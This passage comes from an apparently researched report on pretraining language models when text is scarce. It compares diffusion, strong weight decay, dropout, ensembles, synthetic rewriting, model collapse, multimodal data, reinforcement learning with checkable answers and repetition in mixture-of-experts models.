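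The compute at which diffusion overtakes next-token training also rises quickly with the amount of text. According to the fit in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, it is about

C = 190 × U^2.17.

For 100 million unique tokens, this gives 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 16,000 times the budget for one compute-optimal pass. For 80 trillion tokens, which is in the middle of the range that Epoch AI's estimate implies, it gives about 3 × 10³² FLOP. The law is unreliable when extrapolated this far. At 10 billion tokens, it already predicts about 70 times as much compute as the Python models used in total, though Ni and colleagues judged those models by programming tests instead of loss. But even if the 80-trillion-token figure were 70 times lower, the crossover would still be near 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 10,000 times the estimate that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest training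 run. Diffusion therefore looks more useful for small, valuable collections, such as code in a rare programming language, than for the whole web.

### Is the advantage due to diffusion?

The early comparisons trained the next-token models with the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for repeated text. Diffusion's random masking might therefore just be another way to prevent overfitting, and a method that uses less compute might work as well.

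Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested this with models of about 0.6 billion parameters, trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. In one run, they kept next-token prediction but hid a random share of the input, as in diffusion. In another, they used dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside a network to zero at each training step and scales up the rest, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Dropout is turned off when the model is in use.

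| Training method | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, usual weight decay | 46.8% |
| Next-token prediction with randomly masked input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token prediction, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token prediction, 10% dropout in the feed-forward networks | 51.3% |

Masking the input accounted for nearly all of diffusion's gain, and both conventional methods did better than diffusion. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the rise in held-out loss but barely improved the test scores. In the feed-forward networks, dropout rates of 10 and 30 percent helped a great deal, but 50 percent was too much.

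Other experiments gave different results for masking. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, masking the input of a next-token model did not help, but training it on 16 different word orders brought it close to diffusion. The team concluded that the benefit came from varying the order of prediction. Ni and colleagues found that masking and dropout helped next-token models but left them well behind diffusion. One possible reason for the different results is that Ni and colleagues hid a fixed share of tokens throughout each run, whereas Gao and colleagues drew a new share for every passage. The studies also used different amounts of text and different tests, which may have contributed.

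#### Strong weight decay for both

Xu, Wu and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026) by training both kinds of model with strong weight decay. The table shows the held-out loss for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
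| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay improved both diffusion and next-token models, but it helped next-token models much more and removed diffusion's lead. Xu and colleagues found comparable losses at 140 million and 664 million parameters too. They do not claim that next-token prediction is better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. They had also tuned the weight decay for next-token models and reused it for diffusion.

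This is the best evidence that poor settings for next-token models caused most of the reported gap. It does not directly test the larger runs by Ni and colleagues, who argue that held-out loss can be misleading. In their experiments, next-token models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their loss began to rise. The models had become overconfident, which raises the loss, but the gap between right and wrong answers was still growing. A fair test on programming or general knowledge would need to train both kinds of model at that scale with strong weight decay.

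#### Adding masked text to ordinary training

Masking can still help a well-tuned next-token model a little. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token from both a clean and a masked copy of each passage, then added the two losses, with a weight on the masked one. This requires an extra pass through the network for each training batch but does not change how the finished model generates text.

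With strong weight decay already in place, the addition lowered the loss by 0.006 for a 72-million-parameter model and by 0.03 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It helped at every model size, in all five repetitions with different random seeds, and on computer code. The improvement was equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much unique text.

The test results are less convincing. The largest improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45 to 55 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model went from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Most other changes were within a percentage point or so.

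#### Larger models lose more from a shortage

Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula describes these runs poorly. Because it adds separate terms for model size and text, it predicts that more text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In their 20 combinations of model size and text, the benefit of more text grew with the size of the model. They proposed the formula

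L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

where ρ controls how sharply the limit shifts from model size to text. If text is unlimited, the remaining loss falls as N^(−α), and if the model is unlimited, it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)). These are the same two relations that Michaud and colleagues derived from the idea that models learn separate pieces of knowledge in order of frequency.

When fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, the formula predicted losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for both the Chinchilla formula and Muennighoff and colleagues' version. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' runs best.

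However, the formula does not reliably predict loss at trillions of tokens. It implies that a model with unlimited parameters and text would reach a loss of 0.31, while the fits by Kim and colleagues put that limit at about 1.9, even though both describe small runs well.

### A public contest

Q Labs, a research laboratory working on data efficiency, runs the slowrun benchmark as a public contest called *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Participants train models on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, and the lowest held-out loss wins. The name contrasts with "speedruns", in which text is unlimited and the fastest training wins.

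In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. With 100 million training tokens, an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. This gain is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 3.75-fold gain, because they first tuned their baseline's size and number of epochs, while the Slowrun baseline was a standard training run.

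In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed to train such ensembles by collecting many members from a few long runs instead of training each one from scratch.

- They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles of two epochs and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The high learning rate moves the model away from its current solution, and the low one lets it settle into another. Weight decay moves the opposite way and is strongest just before each copy.
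- After the first cycles, they trained each new copy partly to match the previous one's probabilities. These contain more information than the text alone. If a passage continues with "cat", for example, they might also reveal that "dog" would have been nearly as likely.
- They used a small amount of separate text to decide how much weight each copy should have in the final average.

Two runs of 128 epochs each gave 128 copies. After about 56 epochs, Mandal and colleagues matched an ordinary ensemble of eight models that had taken 256 epochs in total. With the full 256 epochs, the gain in data efficiency rose from about 10 times to 12 times. Nearly four times as much training, 960 epochs, raised it only to 12.9 times.

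Scores on three simple tests averaged 64.4 percent for the ordinary ensemble and 66.0 percent for the longest version of the new method. The standard error on each test was a little over 1 point, so the evidence that the method improves abilities is weaker than the evidence that it lowers loss. Running an ensemble of 128 copies takes a great deal of compute, although eight copies were enough to match the ordinary ensemble after about 67 epochs.

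### From gains to years

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the compute-optimal amount of text grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. A method that needs g times less text therefore postpones a shortage by ln g / ln √5 years, which is two years for a fivefold gain.

| Method | Gain | Delay | Scale of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked text added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times | 4 months | 200 million to 400 million unique tokens |
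| Strong weight decay, one large model (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 11 months | 200 million |
| Diffusion, compared with a weaker baseline (Ni and colleagues) | 3 times | 1.4 years | 0.5 billion |
| Ensemble of five models (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times | 1.6 years | 200 million |
| Unlimited ensemble, extrapolated (Kim and colleagues) | 5.2 times | 2.0 years | 200 million |
| Slowrun ensemble (Q Labs) | 10 times | 2.9 years | 100 million |
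| Copies from a few long runs (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9 times | 3.2 years | 100 million |

These delays cannot be added together, because the methods overlap and all work partly by limiting overfitting. The delays also depend on how fast compute grows. If it grows by only 1.4 times a year, as Nesov expects after 2028, a fivefold gain would provide a delay of almost ten years.

The larger gains also require far more compute than a single compute-optimal pass over the available text would use. A developer with s times less text than is optimal for its compute budget has s² times the compute needed for such a pass, so a fivefold shortage of text leaves 25 times as much. By the 6ND formula, the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained used roughly 11,000 times as much, if each member trained for the 16 epochs that their rule suggests. That corresponds to a text shortage of about 100-fold,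 and the 256-epoch Slowrun ensembles correspond to one of about 300-fold.

Nesov's projections for 2031 imply only a 15-fold data shortage, so developers would not have enough compute for the full versions of these methods by then. The gains are smaller with less surplus compute, as Lovelace and colleagues found for stronger weight decay. The delays in the table are therefore best read as upper limits for the next few years.

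### Better settings or a breakthrough

Most of these gains come from new settings for methods that predate large language models, such as weight decay, dropout, ensembles and distillation. The usual weight decay of 0.1 comes from GPT-3, whose developers had more web text than they could use and little reason to worry about overfitting. Developers who begin to repeat their text can change this setting with almost no extra compute, while distilled ensembles need much more compute during training.

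Diffusion is a more fundamental change because it replaces the task the model learns. So far, though, the comparison with strong weight decay suggests that next-token models can get most of its advantage on repeated text with less compute. The repeated copying and distillation by Mandal and colleagues is a new combination of known techniques, and it raised the gain from 10 times with an ordinary ensemble to 12.9 times.

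A breakthrough would change how quickly models improve as they get more text. The methods of Kim and colleagues instead reduce the text needed by a constant factor. In their fits, the exponent stays near 0.235 with or without these methods, so halving the part of the loss that more text can remove takes about 19 times as much text either way. With an exponent of 0.30, it would take only about ten times as much, and the advantage would grow with scale. A constant factor of ten would close only one of the three to four orders of magnitude between the amounts of language that models and children learn from.

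Another kind of breakthrough would be a large constant gain that needs only a modest surplus of compute and still works with trillions of tokens. Even the largest of these experiments, on code models by Ni and colleagues, used only 10 billion unique tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock implies 6,000 to 10,000 times as many.

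## Machine-written text and other substitutes (2023 to 2026)

Developers who run short of human text can train on text written by models, on images and video, or on problems whose answers a computer can check. The evidence is strongest for having models rewrite existing documents. When text was scarce, rewritten copies made a collection as useful as one about 1.5 to 5 times its size, although the rewriting model had usually learned from far more text than the model being trained. Images and video could supply several times as many tokens as the web's text, but it is unclear how much they improve a model's command of language. Reinforcement learning needs little new text and mainly teaches skills with checkable results.

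### Rewriting documents

Synthetic data comes in two main forms. A model can rewrite a real document, which supplies the content, or write about a topic from scratch, relying on what it learned in training.

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, used the following procedure for rewriting.

1. They took passages of up to 300 tokens from C4, because the rewriting model often lost information in longer ones.
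2. They asked Mistral 7B, a model trained to follow instructions, to paraphrase each passage in a particular style, such as that of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers.
3. They trained a new model on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

The original text stays in the mixture because rewritten text is unusually clean, and a model must also handle typing errors and odd formatting. Models trained only on rewrites were much worse at predicting several kinds of ordinary text.

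A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4 percent on eight general tests after training on 85 billion tokens of C4 and the same amount of rewritten text. Models trained on the original text alone scored 47.4 percent with 85 billion tokens and 47.3 percent with 170 billion. Simpler ways of varying the text, such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random, worked much less well.

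A rewrite may teach a model more than another pass over the original because the model has to make different predictions. One document used in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) states where and when the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, originated. The rewrite asks for the method's origin and then gives the answer. A model trained on both practises recalling the fact from a question as well as continuing the original sentence.

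The developers of Kimi K2 compared rewriting text with repeating it in their 2025 technical report, using accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training for ten passes over the original text gave 23.8 percent, ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4 percent, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9 percent. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) treats ten rewrites per document as the upper end of current practice and lists Qwen3 as another model trained on rewritten text.

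### Rewriting when text is plentiful

Many reported gains come from experiments with no real shortage of text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, claims that well-designed synthetic data can overcome the data wall. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 14 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
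| 10 billion tokens of web text, repeated once | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, all new | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion of model-written continuations | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of good web text and 10 billion of rewrites of it | 49.2% |
| The company's full method | 50.4% |

Doubling the amount of new web text raised the score by only 0.7 points, so a lack of new text was barely limiting the score. Most of the improvement from synthetic text must have come from something else, such as better writing or a format closer to that of the tests. The team estimates that less than 3 percent of web text is conversational, but adding more natural conversations produced only modest gains, so format is probably not the whole explanation.

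The choice of format makes a large difference. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting prompts by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half of each mixture was educational web text from FineWeb and half was rewritten from the same source. Rewriting the text as mathematical problems gave an average score of 15.3, as tables 14.8, and as Wikipedia-style paraphrases 13.1. The FineWeb text used for the rewrites scored 11.8 by itself, and seven of the eight older prompts improved on that. But most of the older prompts failed to beat DCLM-Baseline, another web collection, which scored 13.8 without any rewriting. For ordinary paraphrasing, choosing a better web collection therefore helped about as much as rewriting a weaker one.

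Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same held-out loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and the best share of rewritten text was usually about 30 percent. The team also had plenty of web text, so these results concern training speed rather than data scarcity. The web text used as the baseline was unfiltered, which left a lot of room for improvement.

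Rewriting takes compute that developers could use for more training. Maini and colleagues estimate that producing 85 billion tokens with Mistral 7B took about 25,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as training one of their 1.3-billion-parameter models. In one comparison, *RePro* (2025) accounts for the compute used for rewriting by giving the baseline model an equal amount of extra training, in the form of four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens. The model trained on rewritten text still did better in all five categories of tests.

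Rewriting would take relatively little compute compared with the largest training runs. If a developer used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite 80 trillion tokens ten times, reading and writing the text would take about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. That is about 2 percent of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov expects for the largest models of 2026. The share of chip time would be somewhat higher because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

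### Rewriting when text is scarce

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, reused the set-up of their 2025 experiments, with 200 million tokens of web text and practically unlimited compute. They had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 Wikipedia-style versions of each document, about 3.7 billion tokens in total. They then tuned the mixture, the number of epochs and the weight decay for a 300-million-parameter model.

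The rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as training on 1.48 times as much real text. The gain nearly levelled off by 32 versions. Two ways of combining the versions into one long document did better.

- Placing all the versions of a document one after another, with the original at the end, raised the gain to 1.64 times.
- Splitting the original into parts and inserting a model-written explanation of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times.

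With these long documents, the model could train for about five times as many steps before it overfitted. The benefits also added to those of ensembles, with each method lowering the estimated loss of an ensemble of unlimited size by at least 0.12. Training instead on text that a model of the same kind generated without source documents did not improve this estimate.

Yu and Xiong also trained their models on only about a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. They used a rewriting model with about 1 billion parameters and updated it as training went on.

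1. They trained the student on the original and rewritten text until it stopped improving.
2. They used reinforcement learning to reward the rewriting model for good writing, for staying faithful to the source, and for producing text that the student had not yet mastered but would find useful.
3. They had the updated model rewrite the whole collection again, added the result to the training set, and resumed training the student.

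The process converged after three rounds. The table shows average scores on nine tests. The last column is the amount of new text needed to match rewriting, divided by the amount needed to match repetition.

| Student | Original text | Repetition | Rewriting | All-new text | Gain over repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 5.2 times |
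| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 3.4 times |

The two larger students scored higher with rewrites than with 57 billion and 70 billion tokens of new text. Rewrites of 4 billion tokens are unlikely to cover as many facts as 70 billion new tokens, so the scores probably reflect format as well as knowledge. Yu and Xiong used FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, to judge how useful each rewrite was, and this may have favoured test-like text. But the 1.1-billion-parameter student also predicted held-out web text better when trained on rewrites, with a loss of 2.77 compared with 2.86 when trained on repeated text.

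These gains are larger than the 1.48 to 1.80 times that Kim and colleagues found, partly because the studies measured different things. Kim's team measured loss on web text and compared against a baseline with carefully tuned weight decay. If compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 1.8 times would delay a data shortage by about nine months, and a gain of 3.4 times would delay it by about a year and a half. No one has shown that either gain holds for trillions of tokens.

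### Is the gain just distillation?

In many of these experiments, the rewriting model was larger than the student.

| Source | Student | Rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, main experiments | 1.3 billion parameters | 7 billion |
| Kang and colleagues, main experiments | 100 million to 3 billion | 7 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 8 billion |
| Niklaus and colleagues, default set-up | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |
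| Yu and Xiong, main experiments | 400 million to 2 billion | about 1 billion |

The difference is also larger than the models' sizes suggest. Llama 3.1 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as were in the original text given to Kim's student. Even a small rewriting model can pass on knowledge from its own training, so the student benefits from text it never received. A developer of the most capable model would gain much less from this, because it would have no stronger model to learn from.

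Such knowledge does seem to get through. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, the largest improvement was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The score rose from 34 percent with the original text to 44 percent with only rewritten text. They suggest that the rewriting model corrected mistakes in the web pages. Similarly, the *BeyondWeb* team warns that the model writing the continuations may have added facts of its own.

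Other results suggest that distillation is only part of the explanation. If students mainly absorbed the rewriting model's knowledge, larger rewriting models should produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from an 8-billion-parameter one. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter model and 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter one. The rewriting model does have to follow instructions, and one with 270 million parameters did clearly worse. Kim and colleagues also tried a student five times larger with the same rewriting model, and it gained more from the synthetic text even though it had less to learn from the rewriting model.

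Yu and Xiong came closest to doing without the stronger model. They took a 400-million-parameter model trained only by repeating the available text, taught it to follow instructions, and used it to rewrite that text. This gave a gain of 4.8 times over repetition, compared with 5.2 times with the outside model. However, outside models still scored the rewrites for quality and faithfulness, and the instruction training added some new text.

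A common objection to such results is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem that implies that processing text cannot add information about the world that was not already in the text or in the model doing the processing. But a student model with limited size and training time never learns everything its text contains. Rewriting the text can make more of that information learnable, which helps with the inefficiency of training, but it cannot supply facts that appear in no document and so does not extend the long tail of rare facts.

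### Text written from scratch

Text written from scratch depends even more on the model that generates it. Cosmopedia, an open collection of 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, contains about 27 billion tokens that Mixtral 8x7B wrote from prompts on chosen topics. *BeyondWeb* reports results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, 40 percent of them synthetic. The average score was 58.6 percent with Cosmopedia and 61.1 percent with rewritten text from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's much larger collection, compared with 56.6 percent for web text alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cosmopedia, because the team had to go through the collection almost three times to get enough tokens.

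Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may come from concise writing. In a smaller test by the same team, training on plain summaries of web pages gave a score of 46.7 percent, compared with 47.1 percent for Cosmopedia. Producing the summaries took only an 8-billion-parameter model and a two-line prompt.

Kang and colleagues generated textbooks on topics taken from web pages. Models trained on the textbooks alone had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks began to give a lower loss than web text after about 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, while a mixture with two thirds textbooks remained worse.

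### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model in a series is trained on the output of the previous one.

1. They trained a model on human text.
2. They had it generate a new dataset.
3. They trained the next model on the generated data, and repeated the process.

Rare patterns disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears once in a dataset and a perfect model generates a new dataset of the same size. The phrase will appear once on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that it will not appear, in which case the next model cannot learn it. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 percent. Real models make the problem worse by adding errors and favouring common wording. In one well-known example from the paper, a passage about medieval architecture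 had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth round.

This loss is especially harmful if large collections are valuable mainly for their rare material. But the result depends heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated much less.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that adding new synthetic data to all the earlier data prevented collapse in small language models. They used linear regression to explain why. If each round's data replace the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i², so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its initial value. Accumulation is the more realistic assumption because developers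 still have their old web archives.

Some researchers remain concerned about mixing synthetic and human-written text. Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1 percent of synthetic data harmed a small model. Their experiments showed no such damage from rewritten text, but they considered the results for synthetic textbooks largely consistent with the theory of model collapse. They tested only one round of generation, so their results offer little evidence about damage that builds up over several rounds.

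Faithful rewriting also preserves more variety. Yu and Xiong sorted documents into eight groups by meaning and checked whether the rewrites stayed in the same group. After training, 99 percent of their rewriting model's outputs did, compared with 42 percent before. The rewrites were still slightly more predictable than human text.

Preventing collapse is much easier than replacing human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a bound that keeps the error from growing indefinitely, but it does not show that models keep improving as more synthetic data is added.

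### Images, audio and video

Unlike rewritten text, images and recordings can contain information that nobody has written down, such as how objects move or what a street looks like. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, compared with 510 trillion of text on the indexed web. If every token were as useful as a text token, adding both would multiply the supply by 4.2. That would support about 18 times as much training compute, which is just under two years of growth if compute increases fivefold each year.

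Tokens from different media are unlikely to be equally useful. Much of the detail in a video has little to do with language, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The number of tokens also depends on how finely a developer divides each image or second of video. Speech is the easiest part to use, since software can transcribe it into text.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports on models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters, trained on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. In small models, adding one kind of data often made the model worse at another, because the two competed for capacity. This competition weakened as models and datasets grew, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text did better than separate models for each. The results suggest that large models can benefit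 from other media, but they do not show how many text tokens an hour of video can replace. The organisers of BabyLM, whose entrants trained on far less data, found little benefit from images.

Non-text material could therefore plausibly double the supply from about 100 trillion to 200 trillion tokens, as Nesov assumes, but it is unproven that the added tokens would be as useful as text. Images and video may be worth training on anyway, because users want models that understand them.

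### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model learns from its own attempts at problems. One common method is group relative policy optimization.

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks each one by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. It gives 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.
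3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It then makes the tokens in solutions with positive results more likely and those in solutions with negative results less likely.

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write worked solutions, so a developer with a great deal of compute can get a large amount of training from a modest set of problems.

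When a model trains on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, the new information comes from the problems and the checker. Each right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit, even if the solution is thousands of tokens long, whereas ordinary training provides a correct answer for every token. That bit can still be very useful if it identifies a method that works. But checking answers in mathematics or programming does not teach a model the history of a small town or the rules of a rare card game, so this kind of training cannot replace most of what models learn from text.

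If all eight solutions are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of producing a correct solution in a group of eight. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

### Does it add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests whether such training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. It uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

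pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first problem 50 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95 percent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 26 to 48 percent. With 200 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages 99 percent and the trained model 50 percent.

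The study found this kind of reversal in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. The study concludes that reinforcement learning had not extended the models' abilities beyond those of their base models, but that distillation from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

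One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can guess a short numerical answer despite faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its advantage on some mathematics benchmarks even with many attempts. The objection is weaker for programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a good set of tests.

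Another objection is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. On some tasks, it succeeded where the base model failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can also take a model beyond its base model's abilities. A curriculum could help because training on easier problems can raise the model's success rate on harder ones enough for it to start learning from them.

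The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model assigns some probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so it could produce any solution given enough attempts. But if training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two, the model can solve a problem that it couldn't solve in practice before. The 2025 study is evidence that the runs it examined did not produce this kind of gain, while the longer runs suggest that other runs can.

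Reinforcement learning gives developers a productive use for compute when text is scarce, but it still depends on what the model learned from text. A base model that knows more and reasons better will solve more of the problems at least occasionally, so it will get a useful signal from more of them.

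## Sparse models trained on repeated text (2023 to September 2026)

Nesov's plans for large sparse models depend on repeating text, but the laws he used for repeated text come from dense models. In direct tests, mixture-of-experts models overfitted sooner than dense models with the same number of active parameters, because the damage from repetition depends mostly on total parameters. In the most detailed experiments, sparse models kept their lead over dense models up to 16 repeats and lost it by 32, although dropout restored it. Another kind of sparsity, which sets individual weights to zero, made repeated text more useful.

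### Early evidence

In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models, which learn to fill in hidden stretches of text. Each run processed about 34 billion tokens of C4, either all new or in 256 passes over 134 million tokens. In a dense model with 247 million parameters, repetition lowered accuracy on hidden tokens from 64.6 to 61.7 percent.

To separate the effects of parameters and computation, they varied one while keeping the other about the same.

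- They added parameters by giving every fourth layer 16 experts, two of them active for each token. This model overfitted much more.
- They halved the parameters by using each layer twice. This model overfitted less.
- They kept the parameters fixed and raised the computation up to fourfold by reusing layers more often. The results improved slightly, with no clear increase in overfitting.

A sparse model with 701 million total parameters overfitted almost exactly like a dense one with 784 million, while using 39 percent as much computation. In another test, with 4, 16 and 64 experts per layer, models with more experts overfitted more. However, the 64-expert model did not closely match a much larger dense model, possibly because some of its experts had too little training.

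Ni and colleagues found a similar problem in next-token models trained for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens. A dense model with 1 billion parameters did best, a dense model with 8 billion came second, and a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion total parameters and 1 billion active did worst. Total parameter count does not fully explain this ranking, because the two larger models had the same total and the dense one, which used more computation per token, did better. Among diffusion models, which had not yet begun to overfit, the sparse model generally scored between the two dense ones.

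### Up to 1,024 repeats

The most detailed study is by Jha and colleagues, who trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. Each model processed about 20 tokens per active parameter, for a total of 1.6 billion, 4 billion or 20 billion tokens depending on its size. Within each size, Jha and colleagues kept this total fixed and drew it from fewer and fewer unique tokens, repeating them up to 1,024 times. At 32 repeats, the smallest models had 50 million unique tokens.

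The sparse models had 8 to 128 experts per layer. The experts active for one token always had the same combined width as the dense model's feed-forward network. The design the team used at every size had 64 experts, each a quarter as wide as that network, with four active, making it a 1:16 model. It had 244 million total parameters at the smallest size and 8.5 billion at the largest.

Repeating the text began to harm dense models slightly at about 8 repeats and sharply above 64. It harmed sparse models noticeably at 4. Sparse models still did better than dense models at 16 repeats, but dense models did better at 32. The table shows the loss of the smallest models, averaged over five runs with different random starting parameters.

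| Text | Dense, all new | Dense, 32 repeats | 1:16, all new | 1:16, 32 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 3.17 |
| C4 | 4.86 | 5.27 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| Code | 4.65 | 6.68 | 4.23 | 7.46 |
| Average of 11 held-out collections | 4.81 | 5.48 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

The sparse model did better than the dense model by 0.35 with new text, but worse by 0.84 with 32 repeats, even though it predicted its training text far better. The differences between runs were tiny compared with these gaps.

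With hundreds of repeats, training loss fell almost to zero, and held-out loss peaked and then fell again. Hernandez and colleagues had seen a similar peak when they repeated a small part of the data. This second fall in held-out loss is of little practical use here, because new text still gave much better results.

The smallest models were also poorly trained, so their exact numbers are weaker evidence. According to the listed settings, 1.6 billion tokens amount to about 1,500 training steps, but the learning rate was set to rise for the first 2,000. The description of the routing tests implies about 4,000 steps instead. Either way, the learning rate was still rising for at least half of the run. A loss of 4.86 on C4 after 1.6 billion new tokens is also high. Kim and colleagues' standard method reached 3.75 on web text from 200 million unique tokens, though with larger models and different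 test text. The models with 1 billion active parameters showed the same pattern as the smallest ones, and warm-up was a much smaller part of their training.

### Why total parameters matter

Jha and colleagues made their models sparser in two ways, by adding experts and by widening the experts while activating fewer of them. Both increased total parameters and made repetition more harmful. Dense models also fit this pattern. The 200-million-parameter dense model's response to repetition fell between those of two sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although each sparse model had only 80 million active parameters.

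The losses in the table suggest that the damage from repetition is roughly proportional to total parameters. Thirty-two repeats raised the average loss by 0.67 in the dense model and by 1.86 in the sparse one, which is 2.8 times as much for a model with 3.0 times as many total parameters. This agrees with the measure that Chai and Xiong derived from dense models, which is extra epochs times parameters, divided by unique tokens. If "parameters" means total parameters, the measure also explains why sparse models get worse after fewer repeats. The dense model began to get worse at 8 repeats, where the measure is 2.9, and the sparse model at 4 repeats, where it is 1.8.

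Jha and colleagues measured increases about a fifth or a sixth as large as Chai and Xiong's formula gives at four bytes per token. Differences in training could explain this, since a poorly trained model also memorizes less. The formula is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting a particular loss.

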